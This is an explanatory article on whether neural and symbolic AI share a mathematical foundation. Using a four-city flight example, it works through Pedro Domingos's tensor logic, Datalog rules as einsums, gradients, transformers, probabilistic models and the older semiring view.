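# Whether neural and symbolic AI can share one mathematical foundation, and the case for and against merging them

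## Logic programs, tensors and what a shared foundation would mean

Symbolic AI and neural networks are the two main traditions in artificial intelligence. A symbolic system derives conclusions from facts and rules that people usually write by hand in a formal language. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from examples. Neurosymbolic AI is any system that combines neural networks with symbolic representation and reasoning.

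Researchers usually combine neural and symbolic AI by connecting a neural module to a symbolic one. In *Tensor Logic*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos (2025) proposed a deeper merger. He argued that the two traditions already rest on the same mathematics and differ only in their atomic data type, which is real numbers for neural AI and true/false values for symbolic AI. He designed a programming language, tensor logic, around this shared mathematics. Judging the proposal requires a little logic programming and tensor algebra, which a network of four flights is enough to illustrate.

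### Facts, rules and the fixpoint

Datalog is a simple logic programming language, and its programs consist of facts and rules. A fact names a relation and the objects that stand in it. Take four cities, A, B, C and D, with flights from A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D. In Datalog these are four facts:

```
Flight(A, B)
Flight(A, C)
Flight(B, D)
Flight(C, D)
```

A rule has a head, an arrow that reads as "if", and a body in which commas mean "and":

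```
TwoLeg(x, z) ← Flight(x, y), Flight(y, z)
```

Here x, y and z are variables, and the rule means that there is a two-leg trip from x to z if there is a flight from x to y and one from y to z. Datalog treats any statement it can neither look up nor derive as false, so the absence of Flight(D, A) means there is no flight from D to A.

Database researchers split such a rule into two operations, a join and a projection. A join matches the tuples of two relations on their shared arguments, where a tuple is one row of a relation, such as (A, B). The shared argument here is y, the stopover, and the join produces two triples, (A, B, D) and (A, C, D). A projection then drops the arguments that the head does not mention, in this case y, which turns both triples into (A, D). Since a relation is a set, the duplicate disappears and the program derives one fact, TwoLeg(A, D), which does not show that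 there are two ways to get from A to D. Each operation can itself be written as a Datalog rule. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give `Q(x,y,z) :- R(x,y), S(y,z)` for a join and `Q(x) :- R(x,y)` for a projection, with `:-` in place of the arrow.

Datalog also allows recursion, which means that a relation can appear in its own definition:

```
Reach(x, y) ← Flight(x, y)
Reach(x, z) ← Flight(x, y), Reach(y, z)
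```

One way to run this program is forward chaining, which applies the rules to the known facts repeatedly. The first round turns the four flights into four Reach facts. The second adds Reach(A, D). The third adds nothing, so the program is at its fixpoint, the state at which applying the rules again changes nothing. *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2012) works through a slightly more complicated network, with links from a to b, b to c and c to d, plus a loop from c to itself. The program has four reachable pairs after one round, six after two and seven after three, and a fourth round adds none. The loop doesn't keep the program from stopping, because going round it only produces pairs that the program already has.

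Forward chaining always stops because Datalog has no function symbols, so a program cannot construct new objects. With n cities there are at most n² possible Reach facts, and every round either adds at least one new fact or ends the run. More generally, Ketsman and Koutris (2022) state in *Modern Datalog Engines* that, for a fixed program, forward chaining terminates in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input.

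Backward chaining starts from the question instead. Asked for Reach(A, D), the system finds no matching fact, so it picks a rule whose head matches and tries to satisfy the body. The body requires a flight from A to some city y, and Reach(y, D). City B works because Flight(A, B) is a fact and Reach(B, D) follows from Flight(B, D). Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, runs this way. Green and colleagues explain that backward chaining concentrates on the facts relevant to the question, while forward chaining can use decades of database engineering to handle data that does not fit in memory.

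In Datalog both procedures are sound, meaning that every conclusion they derive follows from the facts and rules. The conclusions can still be false if a fact or rule is false. For example, if someone lists a flight that does not exist, the program will derive trips that nobody can take.

### Tensors, einsum and gradient descent

A tensor is an array of values addressed by any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a single number has none. A video, to take an example from Domingos, is a tensor with four indices: the frame, two pixel coordinates and the colour channel. The flights fit in a 4 by 4 matrix, with origins as rows and destinations as columns:

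| From \ to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix and the list of facts hold the same information. The matrix is sparse, with zeros in twelve of its sixteen cells, so the list is a more compact way to store it. The difference is large at realistic sizes, because a matrix for a thousand cities needs a million cells, while the list grows only with the number of flights. Whether the list and the matrix count as one object depends on the definition of a tensor. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, defines a tensor as an array. *The Syntax and Semantics of einsum* (Wenig, Blacher and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from positions to values, regardless of how a computer stores them. Under the second definition, the list and the matrix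 are the same tensor in two storage formats.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying tensors and adding up the results, and einsum (short for Einstein summation) is a compact notation for it. Einstein dropped the summation signs from such formulas in 1916, and the Python library NumPy gained an einsum function in 2011, as *It's All Just Vectorization* (2026) recounts. The first case to understand is matrix multiplication:

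```
C[i,k] = Σ_j A[i,j] · B[j,k]        in einsum notation:  ij, jk → ik
```

To get the entry of C in row i and column k, take row i of A and column k of B, multiply them pairwise and add. If the row is (1, 2) and the column is (4, 5), the entry is 1·4 + 2·5 = 14. The letters determine everything. A letter that two inputs share lines them up, and a letter that is missing to the right of the arrow tells the computer to sum over that index. Yang and Shan (2026), in *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation*, show how much changes with the letters alone, using the vectors (3, 2) and (20, 10):

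| Letters | Result | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| x, x → (nothing) | 80 | inner product |
| x, x → x | (60, 20) | elementwise product |
| x, y → xy | rows (60, 30) and (40, 20) | outer product |
| x, y → y | (100, 50) | none |

In Wenig and colleagues' definition, the entries can come from any commutative semiring, not only the real numbers. A commutative semiring is roughly a set of values with a well-behaved addition and multiplication.

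A typical neural network layer computes an einsum of the input with a tensor of weights, then applies a function called the elementwise nonlinearity to each entry of the result. Without this function, stacked layers would be equivalent to a single layer, since the product of two weight matrices is another matrix. One common choice is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another is the step function, which maps positive numbers to 1 and everything else to 0. Domingos gives a one-unit example with weights (0.2, 1.9, −0.7, 3) and inputs (0, 1, 1, 0). The products sum to 1.2, which the step function maps to 1.

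Gradient descent is the standard way to find the weights. The programmer chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The computer works out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A step function's slope is zero wherever it is defined, so this example uses the same unit without one. The unit produced 1.2 when the right output was 2, so the squared error is 0.64. The slope for each weight is 2 × (1.2 − 2) times that weight's input, which is −1.6 for the two middle weights and 0 for the outer ones. With a step size of 0.1, the middle weights move to 2.06 and −0.54. The output rises to 1.52 and the loss falls to about 0.23. Training repeats this over many examples.

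Einsum suits the procedure well because, leaving the nonlinearity aside, the derivative of a product of tensors with respect to one of them is the product of the others. Domingos can therefore write the gradient of a tensor logic program as another tensor logic program. Wenig and colleagues make the related point that einsum together with elementwise addition is closed under differentiation, though their statement is about real-number arithmetic and doesn't extend to true/false values, which have no slopes.

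### What each tradition does well and badly

*(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues on a July 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, gives a fair version of the standard account of each side's strengths and weaknesses. Neural networks excel at perception and at finding statistical patterns, but they struggle with explainability, data efficiency and reasoning under constraints. Symbolic systems offer formal guarantees, transparency and a way to include explicit knowledge, but they are brittle in noisy conditions. Domingos adds that the classic symbolic languages, LISP and Prolog, scale poorly and don't support learning, while PyTorch and TensorFlow, the libraries people use to build neural networks, don't help with automated reasoning. He says existing hybrids often end up with the shortcomings of both approaches.

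In the flights example, someone who doubts TwoLeg(A, D) can read its derivation, which consists of a flight from A to B and another from B to D. Datalog's soundness holds for every possible network of flights, including those nobody has tested. But the program can't use a photograph of a departures board until a person or another system turns it into facts. A neural network can do that, and can improve with more photographs, but there is no proof that it will read the next board correctly, however good its record.

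Symbolic systems can scale in some settings and can learn from data, so the standard account is too crude on both points. Ketsman and Koutris survey Datalog engines that run in parallel and analyse large bodies of program code. Inductive logic programming is a field devoted to inducing rules from data, and a system of that kind might recover the two Reach rules from a small table of flights and connections. Symbolic systems have more difficulty learning at scale from raw data such as images and text.

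### Four meanings of "one foundation"

The claim that neural and symbolic AI share a foundation could mean that they have a common notation, a common semantics, the same guarantees or the same ability to learn. *Tensor Logic* makes a case for all four. A reader can accept one and reject another, so later sections test which of them hold.

A common notation is the least demanding kind of shared foundation. It requires only that people can write both kinds of program in the same symbols, and it can leave open which expressions are valid and what they mean. Programmers used einsum notation for more than a decade before anyone gave it a formal definition. Yang and Shan report that PyTorch accepts the expression `ii → i`, which picks out the diagonal of a matrix, while the Semiring Einsum library gives an error.

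A common semantics is a single definition of what the expressions mean, precise enough to prove when two of them must have the same value. Wenig and colleagues supplied one for einsum and proved, among other things, that regrouping a product leaves its result unchanged. Yang and Shan then verified rewriting rules in Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) makes the most general attempt for neurosymbolic systems. It defines inference as a sum or integral over the possible assignments of values to symbols, where each term multiplies a logical value by a degree of belief. More than two dozen existing systems fit this definition, partly because it leaves the choice of logic open. That choice changes the answers, as the paper's running example shows, the sentence that happiness requires coffee or a publication. Under Boolean logic, a happy person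 must have at least one of them for the sentence to be true. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values from 0 to 1, and the sentence is completely true if "has coffee" and "has a publication" are each half true.

The same guarantees would mean that a merged system keeps properties such as soundness. Hitzler and colleagues use a self-driving car to show why a clear semantics is not enough for this. Suppose the car must never violate certain safety conditions. If the engineers build that rule into the loss, training makes violations less likely but does not exclude them. If they put the same rule, with the same meaning, in a final reasoning layer that every decision must pass, the layer does exclude violations. However, it can only reason about what it receives, so it would not correct a misread traffic light.

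De Smet and De Raedt explicitly leave learning out of their definition, so it doesn't address whether gradient descent will find the logical procedures that a network can represent. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Mind The Gap* using graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. They calculated weights that make such a network execute two algorithms exactly: breadth-first search, which explores all neighbours before going further, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. They also trained networks on examples. On graphs larger than those in training, the trained networks averaged 95% accuracy for breadth-first search and 87% for Bellman-Ford. They did not calculate weights for depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up. Networks trained on it were about 99% accurate at the graph sizes used in training but only 12%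 accurate on larger graphs.

Their explanation is that gradient descent favours shallow, parallel algorithms over long sequential ones. The training records for depth-first search are also longer and more complicated, but there is decent evidence that neither property is to blame, at least for this kind of network. When they stretched the breadth-first records into sequences that handle one neighbour at a time, accuracy stayed at 93%. Simplifying the depth-first records left accuracy at 12%.

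*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two-layer transformers, small versions of the architecture behind large language models, learn depth-first search under an idealised form of gradient descent and generalise to graphs they have not seen. The 12% is therefore not a general limit of gradient descent. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) shows that transformers with a finite alphabet and standard position encodings can learn to generalise to longer inputs only within TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, even when they write out intermediate steps. With a growing alphabet, they can simulate any Turing machine. Both results depend on details of the architecture and encoding, which a proof that tensor algebra can express every Datalog program would not address.

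## The claim that logical rules and tensor sums are one operation

Domingos bases tensor logic on two identities. The first is that a relation is a compact way to store a sparse Boolean tensor, whose entries are all 0 or 1, and mostly 0. The second is that a Datalog rule is an einsum over such tensors followed by a step function. Both are correct and take a few lines to check. More ambitiously, he argues that nearly everything else in AI reduces to the same operation.

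### The two identities

The flights illustrate the first identity, since the list and the 4 by 4 matrix hold the same information. The identity holds for relations with any number of arguments. A relation between an origin, a destination and an airline corresponds to a tensor with three indices, where each 1 marks a tuple in the relation. The list saves more space with each extra argument. A thousand cities and a hundred airlines need a tensor of 100 million cells, while the list has one row for each route an airline flies.

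For the second identity, take the rule for two-leg trips and its translation:

```
TwoLeg(x, z) ← Flight(x, y), Flight(y, z)           Datalog
TwoLeg[x, z] = step(Flight[x, y] Flight[y, z])      tensor logic
```

Writing two tensors side by side means multiplying them, and an index that is missing on the left, here y, is one to sum over. The multiplication produces an array with three indices and 64 cells. A cell is 1 only if both flights exist, which is the case at (A, B, D) and (A, C, D), the same two triples that the database join produced. The projection then sums over the stopover y. For the pair (A, D) the sum has four terms, one for each possible stopover:

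```
via A: 0·0    via B: 1·1    via C: 1·1    via D: 0·0    total: 2
```

The total for every other pair is 0. The step function turns the 2 into a 1, and the resulting matrix contains only the fact TwoLeg(A, D).

The 2 is the number of two-leg routes from A to D. Datalog loses this number when it drops the duplicate row. Ordinary addition keeps duplicates, and the step function removes them. Without it, any rule that uses TwoLeg would take the 2 as an input, and the program would count derivations instead of recording truth values.

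In general, multiplying 0s and 1s acts as "and", because the product is 1 exactly when every factor is 1. Adding them and then applying the step function acts as "or", because the sum is positive exactly when at least one term is 1. The einsum and step function together therefore test whether some y makes the whole body true, which is what the rule means. Shah and Zadrozny (2026) used this construction in *Implementing Tensor Logic* to compute ancestors among 1,972 people in a biblical genealogy.

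The proof works only if every term is zero or positive, because a negative term can let one derivation cancel another. The one-unit network described earlier had a weight of −0.7, so it isn't a Datalog rule, although its equation has the same form as one. It is more accurate to say that real-valued einsums generalise Datalog rules than to call the two identical.

The identity also holds without a step function if "or" replaces addition, so that 1 + 1 = 1. This version is closer to how Domingos presents the idea in Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Pedro Domingos* (2025), where he says that the only difference between an einsum and a rule is that one operates on real numbers and the other on Booleans. That is fair as long as the data type includes the rules for adding and multiplying, which also change.

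Other rules translate just as directly. If two relations in a rule's body share no arguments, their join contains every combination of their tuples, and the corresponding tensor operation is the outer product. If they share all their arguments and the head keeps them, as in a rule for flights that are both cheap and direct, the operation is the elementwise product.

Several rules with the same head need more care. Suppose a trip is either a direct flight or a two-leg trip, and an airline adds a direct flight from A to D. Domingos defines equations with the same left-hand side as implicitly summed. If each equation has its own step function, the entry for (A, D) is then 1 + 1 = 2, which is no longer a truth value. The step function has to come after the sum:

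```
Trip[x, z] = step(Flight[x, z] + Flight[x, y] Flight[y, z])
```

Shah and Zadrozny put the threshold in this position in their code.

### Tensor equations and how they run

A program in Domingos's language is a set of tensor equations, the language's only kind of statement. The left-hand side of an equation names the tensor to compute. The right-hand side performs a series of joins, projects the result onto the indices on the left, and optionally applies a function of one variable to each element. Tensors can hold real numbers, integers or Booleans, and round brackets instead of square ones mark a tensor as Boolean. The language also accepts Datalog syntax, so a Datalog program is also a tensor logic program.

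An index can be a word as well as a number. When a program reads a file containing the words "Alice loves Bob", it produces a Boolean matrix indexed by position and word, which is equivalent to three facts: M(0, Alice), M(1, loves) and M(2, Bob). The text is therefore already a relation, and a neural network can take it as input.

Both of Datalog's inference procedures also work with tensor equations. In forward chaining, the computer executes the equations in turn, calculating whatever elements it has the inputs for. It repeats this until there is nothing new to calculate or the program meets a stopping criterion. Datalog doesn't need a stopping criterion, but real-valued equations may need one because their values can keep changing indefinitely.

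In backward chaining, each equation works like a function that the query calls. To answer TwoLeg(A, D), the computer uses only the row of flights out of A and the column of flights into D. Both are (0, 1, 1, 0), so their dot product is 2, which is above zero, and the answer is 1. Forward chaining would compute all sixteen pairs.

If the computer finds neither data nor an equation for an element, it uses 0. For Boolean tensors, this matches how Datalog treats missing facts. The default is riskier for measurements, because a missing temperature would be treated as zero.

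Domingos also permits several conveniences, including index arithmetic such as i−1 and functions such as softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. He says they don't increase what the language can express, which is true of these two. A programmer could replace i−1 with a relation that lists consecutive numbers. Each softmax weight depends on the whole row, so softmax isn't an elementwise function, but three ordinary equations can compute it. The first exponentiates every score, the second sums each row and takes the reciprocal, and the third multiplies each exponential by its row's reciprocal.

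An asterisk before an index makes the computer overwrite old values instead of storing each new one. When a host of Machine Learning Street Talk objected that the asterisk was an addition to the language, Domingos replied that programs can do without it and that its purpose is to save memory.

### Gradients as programs

Suppose the flight table is uncertain, and P[x, y] is a real number for how strongly the system believes in a flight from x to y. Leave out the step function for now. The score for a two-leg trip is then:

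```
S[x, z] = P[x, y] P[y, z]
```

Suppose the two legs through B have strengths 0.9 and 0.5, and the two through C have strengths 0.2 and 0.5. The score for (A, D) is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is about 0.20, and its slope with respect to the score is 2 × (0.55 − 1) = −0.9.

Under Domingos's derivative rule, the slope for each leg depends on the strength of its partner. For the flight from A to B, it is −0.9 times the strength of the flight from B to D, or −0.45. For the flight from B to D, it is −0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81. Gradient descent raises both strengths, and raises the second one more because its partner is stronger. If GS stands for the slopes of the loss with respect to S, and GP for those with respect to P, two more tensor equations calculate all of them:

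```
GP[x, y] = GS[x, z] P[y, z]
GP[y, z] = GS[x, z] P[x, y]
```

The gradient has two equations because P occurs twice in the original, as the first leg and as the second, and the language sums equations with the same left-hand side. In this sense, the gradient of a tensor logic program is another tensor logic program. If the original equation ends in a nonlinearity, the gradient is also multiplied by the slope of that nonlinearity. For a step function the slope is zero, so the gradient is too. To train a logical rule, a programmer therefore has to relax its Boolean tensors to real numbers first, then threshold them afterwards if the result should be a logical rule.

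Different examples can also need different derivations. A direct connection uses one rule, while a chain of five flights uses the recursive rule several times. Domingos handles this with an existing method, backpropagation through structure, which updates an equation's parameters once for each time it appears in an example's derivation. By default, the system learns every tensor that the programmer doesn't supply as data, though the programmer can hold some constant.

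### Neural networks as equations

A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network in which each layer of units feeds the next. If every layer uses the same nonlinearity, a single equation describes the entire network:

```
X[i, j] = sig(W[i, j, k] X[i−1, k])
```

Here i is the layer, j a unit in that layer, k a unit in the layer before, W the weights, and sig the sigmoid function. Suppose the input layer holds the values 1 and 2, and a unit in the next layer has weights 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the unit's value is sig(0) = 0.5. The tensor X occurs on both sides of the equation, much as Reach did in the recursive flight program. Forward chaining computes the first layer, then the second, and so on, so running the network follows the same procedure as deriving facts.

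Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. It takes five equations. Below, X[p, d] is the embedding of the word at position p, which is the vector that stands for it, and q is a second position:

```
Query[p, k] = WQ[k, d] X[p, d]
Key[p, k]   = WK[k, d] X[p, d]
Val[p, v]   = WV[v, d] X[p, d]
Comp[p, q.] = softmax(Query[p, k] Key[q, k] / sqrt(Dk))
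Attn[p, v]  = Comp[p, q] Val[q, v]
```

The first three multiply the embeddings by learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value for each position. The fourth compares the query at p with the key at every q and converts the scores to weights. The dot after q marks the index along which the weights add up to 1. Scaling the scores using Dk, the number of entries in each key vector, keeps them in a reasonable range. The fifth takes a weighted sum of the values. If "loves" gives weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the three words of "Alice loves Bob", and their values are 10, 20 and 30, the result is 6 + 2 + 9 = 17.

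The last equation has the same form as the two-leg rule. It matches two tensors on a shared index, here q instead of the stopover y, and sums over it. Comp is in effect a graded relation between positions, with weights where Flight has 0s and 1s.

In his paper, Domingos expresses a complete transformer in about a dozen equations. The first combines a Boolean relation with a real-valued tensor. The relation, X(p, t), represents the text and is true when position p contains token t (a word or part of one). The tensor is a table of embeddings, and multiplying the relation by it gives the vector for the token at each position.

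Graph neural networks mix the two types even more directly. In the equation

```
Agg[n, l, d] = Neig(n, m) Z[m, l, d]
```

Neig is a relation that could have come from a Datalog program, and Z holds the features the network has calculated for each node in layer l. In the flight graph, if a feature is 3 for B and 5 for C, the equation gives A the value 8 for that feature. The zeros in the relation exclude every city that A has no flight to. A programmer who derived Neig from logical rules could use it in this equation without converting it, which is the paper's best example of what a single language makes easier.

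The equations are also short, but that is weaker evidence for a shared foundation. Much of an ordinary transformer program is code for data loading, memory management and other practical tasks that a dozen equations leave to the underlying system.

### Probabilities as joins and projections

A probabilistic graphical model represents the joint probability of many variables as a product of smaller tables, called factors, each involving only a few of the variables. Inference uses two operations. The pointwise product multiplies two factors wherever their shared variables agree, and marginalisation sums over a variable to eliminate it. In Domingos's terms, the pointwise product is a tensor join and marginalisation is a tensor projection.

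Suppose there is fog at D with probability 0.2, and a flight to D is late with probability 0.7 in fog and 0.1 otherwise. One equation gives the overall probability of a delay:

```
Late[d] = CPT[d, f] Fog[f]
```

CPT is the table of conditional probabilities, and the equation sums over fog and no fog, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22. To compute a conditional probability, the program runs twice. It returns 0.14 when both the query (fog) and the evidence (a late flight) are entered as facts, and 0.22 when only the evidence is. The probability of fog given a late flight is 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64.

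This works well until two variables have a common cause. For example, two flights to D may each have the probabilities above. One equation computes the probability that the first flight is late, another does the same for the second, and a third multiplies the results. This gives a probability of 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.05, that both are late. The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.106, more than twice as high, because the same fog can delay both flights. A single equation that joins all the tables before it sums over the fog gives the right answer.

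According to Domingos's slides, a tensor logic program computes correct probabilities in time proportional to its size if no tensor appears on more than one right-hand side. The incorrect version breaks this condition because Fog appears on two. Joining more tables at once restores correctness, but the joined table can become exponentially large. Thirty yes/no variables, for example, have about a billion combinations. The usual alternatives are approximate and can also be expressed in tensor logic. Forward chaining on the original equations corresponds to loopy belief propagation, and replacing a full sum with a random subset of its terms corresponds to sampling.

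The mapping for graphical models is therefore sound, but tensor logic inherits their difficulties. Domingos criticises earlier languages that combined logic and probability, including his own Markov logic, for the amount of computation that inference requires. A program that needs exact probabilities over many interdependent variables would have the same problem in tensor logic.

### Inventing predicates by factoring a table

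Some inductive logic programming systems can introduce relations that do not appear in the data, which is called predicate invention. Domingos argues that tensor decomposition, which rewrites a large tensor as a product of smaller ones, generalises predicate invention.

The flights show what he has in mind. Suppose there are two waves of flights, one in the morning from A to B and C, and one in the evening from B and C to D. The data list only the four flights and say nothing about waves. A decomposition could recover them:

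```
Flight[x, y] = Departs[x, w] Arrives[y, w]
```

The hidden index w has two values, one for each wave. Departs is 1 for A in the first wave and for B and C in the second. Arrives is 1 for B and C in the first wave and for D in the second. Multiplying the two matrices reproduces the flight matrix exactly. As a Datalog rule, the same equation means that there is a flight from x to y if x has departures and y has arrivals in the same wave, and Departs and Arrives are invented predicates. For a thousand cities and two waves, these two matrices would need 4,000 numbers, while the flight matrix would need a million. Domingos uses the Tucker decomposition, which adds a small core tensor to specify how the hidden indices combine. This example doesn't need the core because each wave pairs only with itself.

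In practice gradient descent would have to find the two smaller tensors, and it works with real numbers. Domingos's proposal is to threshold the result into Booleans at the end. That step can go wrong even when the decomposition is perfect. The following tensors also reproduce the flight matrix, up to rounding:

| City | Departs, w = 1 | Departs, w = 2 | Arrives, w = 1 | Arrives, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
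| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The entry for a flight from A to D, for example, is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, which is correct. But if a programmer changes every positive number to 1 and every other number to 0, the rule derives nine flights, including one from A to D and one from B to itself. Five of the nine don't exist. The loss is zero for both decompositions, so training doesn't favor the one with a logical reading. Adding a penalty on values far from 0 and 1 to the method might fix this.

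Tensor decomposition generalises predicate invention in the sense that suitable Boolean factors are a special case of real-valued ones. This does not establish that gradient descent will find the Boolean ones.

Domingos makes a related claim about learning rules. One equation can represent every set of rules with the same pattern of joins:

```
Trip[x, z] = step(W[r, s] Rel[r, x, y] Rel[s, y, z])
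```

If r and s can each be a flight or a train, setting W[flight, train] to 1 and the other entries to 0 produces the rule that a trip is a flight followed by a train ride. Learning W, with a smooth function in place of the step function, means choosing among the four possible rules and their combinations. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Domingos contrasts this with inductive logic programming, which searches through candidate rules one at a time. He calls inductive logic programming extremely inefficient.

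A host objected that a large, fully connected network can also represent almost anything, but that training one this way fails in practice because it has too many degrees of freedom. Domingos agreed that structure matters. He answered that a programmer can add equations that express beliefs about the structure without fixing it completely, then train, inspect the result and revise. That is a reasonable way to work, but it leaves much of the discovery to the programmer.

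### The argument for merging

Domingos argues that fields advance rapidly once they find the right language, as physics did with calculus, circuit design with Boolean logic and databases with relational algebra. He thinks AI still lacks one. The language he wants would hide everything that isn't AI, make it easy to add knowledge, reason and learn automatically, produce transparent and reliable models, and scale. Python's libraries and Prolog each meet only some of these requirements, so he concludes that the neural and symbolic traditions have to merge.

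Deep learning fits the historical part of Domingos's argument poorly, because it took off in Python, which he considers badly suited to AI. Researchers can also want all the properties on his list without needing one language that has them all, since a programmer can already call a Datalog engine from Python.

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Domingos gave three reasons why einsum in existing libraries isn't enough. The first is that tensor logic is easier to read and write. The second is that a system built around one operation could run it much faster than current libraries do; he said he had given up on einsum in some programs because it was slow. The third, which he called the most important, is that the same construct handles symbolic work, numerical work and any mixture of them. The speed advantage depends on engineering that hasn't been done yet. Only the third reason bears on a shared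 foundation, and the graph network with a logical relation inside it is a real example of such a mixture.

He argues against the alternative on the grounds that existing hybrids often end up "having the shortcomings of both". Suppose, for example, that a neural network reads the departures board and passes the flights to a Datalog program. If the network misreads a city, the program applies its rules correctly but derives trips that don't exist. If the airport introduces a kind of ticket that no rule covers, the program can't handle it.

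But "often" is a claim about how existing systems turn out, and Domingos gave no source for it in 2025. The 2026 version of the paper cites *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 book edited by Hitzler and Sarker, without a chapter or page. The citation therefore doesn't identify a system that failed in this way or any count of how many did, and the charge needs more specific evidence. The journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* describes the field's goal as the reverse, to combine the strengths of both sides while overcoming their weaknesses, but this doesn't show that existing systems achieve it.

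The modules are also not always as separate as the charge implies. In DeepProbLog, a system that Shah and Zadrozny describe, neural networks supply probabilities to a logic program, and gradients flow through both parts during training, so training on a wrong conclusion can already correct the network that misread the board. Rewriting the departures example in tensor logic would not stop the network from misreading a city.

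### The proposal since October 2025

The 2026 paper is a submission to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence, which lists the decision on it as "Reject", although the journal's template makes it look like a published article. The text is nearly identical to the 2025 version. The main addition is a comparison with two earlier approaches. Domingos writes that Markov logic combines logic with probability, while tensor logic combines logic with embeddings, which he considers the main source of neural networks' power. He also contrasts tensor logic with logic tensor networks, which are based on fuzzy logic, and argues that tensor logic still treats uncertainty soundly under suitable restrictions.

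An anonymous reviewer for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence rated the paper "Bad" overall, mainly because earlier work contained its ideas. The reviewer also called the technical quality weak, but did not dispute that rules and einsums correspond. An objection that the correspondence is well known tends to support the view that it is correct.

Domingos has continued to present the proposal, including at the ODSC AI conference in April 2026, where he again offered it as one language for all of AI. He claimed somewhat less on Machine Learning Street Talk, where he conceded that no programming language is best for everything. He also said there that tensor logic is the scaffolding for building the "master algorithm" he has long hoped for, a single method that could learn anything, and not the algorithm itself.

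People other than Domingos have written most of the implementations so far. One of the podcast's hosts had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, implement the paper in an afternoon. In January 2026, Shah and Zadrozny released what they describe as the first open-source implementation, along with experiments on learned embeddings. Another developer offers a Python package that he or she calls a "vibe coded" version of Domingos's paper, meaning that an AI model wrote the code from prompts. It runs on NumPy, with PyTorch and JAX as options. These projects show that the language is easy to build on existing libraries, but the speed Domingos hopes for would require a version written directly for graphics processors. His slides list a version in Nvidia's CUDA as a next step.

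## The older view that both are sums of products over different number systems

Domingos translates a Datalog rule into ordinary arithmetic, then uses a step function to turn the result back into a truth value. Researchers in database theory and weighted logic programming had already kept the rule as it was and changed what "plus" and "times" mean. In their view, a Datalog rule and a matrix product are the same expression, a sum of products, over two different semirings. This idea is at least 18 years older than tensor logic and more exact in several respects.

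### One query in three semirings

A semiring is a set of values with an addition, a multiplication and two special values, 0 and 1. None of these needs to have its everyday meaning, but they must obey the following laws:

```
a + b = b + a              (a + b) + c = a + (b + c)      a + 0 = a
(a · b) · c = a · (b · c)  a · 1 = 1 · a = a              a · 0 = 0 · a = 0
a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c                (b + c) · a = b · a + c · a
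```

In a commutative semiring, a · b = b · a also holds. The laws don't require subtraction, so truth values form a commutative semiring, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication.

Suppose the fares are 3 from A to B, 4 from B to D, 2 from A to C and 6 from C to D. The two-leg query from A to D adds up one product for each possible stopover:

```
TwoLeg(A, D) = Flight(A,A)·Flight(A,D) + Flight(A,B)·Flight(B,D)
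             + Flight(A,C)·Flight(C,D) + Flight(A,D)·Flight(D,D)
```

Only the two middle products involve flights that exist. The same expression answers three different questions:

| | True/false | Counting | Cheapest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | or | + | minimum |
| Multiplication | and | × | + |
| The semiring's 0 | false | 0 | ∞ |
| The semiring's 1 | true | 1 | 0 |
| Via B | true and true = true | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
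| Via C | true and true = true | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| TwoLeg(A, D) | true | 2 | 7 |

The first column needs no step function, because "true or true" is already true. The second gives the number of routes, and the third gives the lowest fare.

The value of a missing flight also depends on the semiring. In the third column it is infinity, because the minimum of a fare and infinity is the fare. A program that filled the gaps with 0, tensor logic's default, would find a free trip from A to D via A.

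Recursive programs can also work over different semirings. *Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (Abo Khamis, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) gives one program for paths of any length. With true/false values, it finds which cities are connected. With minimum and addition, it finds the cheapest route between every pair, and with a semiring that keeps the two lowest values, it would return both 7 and 8 for the trip from A to D. The semiring also affects whether such a program ever stops.

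Tensor logic has a partial counterpart to this. Domingos lets programmers replace the sum in an equation by writing `max=` or `avg=`, which he presents as conveniences. But the multiplication stays, and the cheapest-fare query needs addition instead. A programmer could get around this by storing e to the power of minus each fare. Multiplying two of these numbers adds the fares, so the larger of e⁻⁷ and e⁻⁸ belongs to the cheaper route, and taking the negative logarithm recovers its fare of 7.

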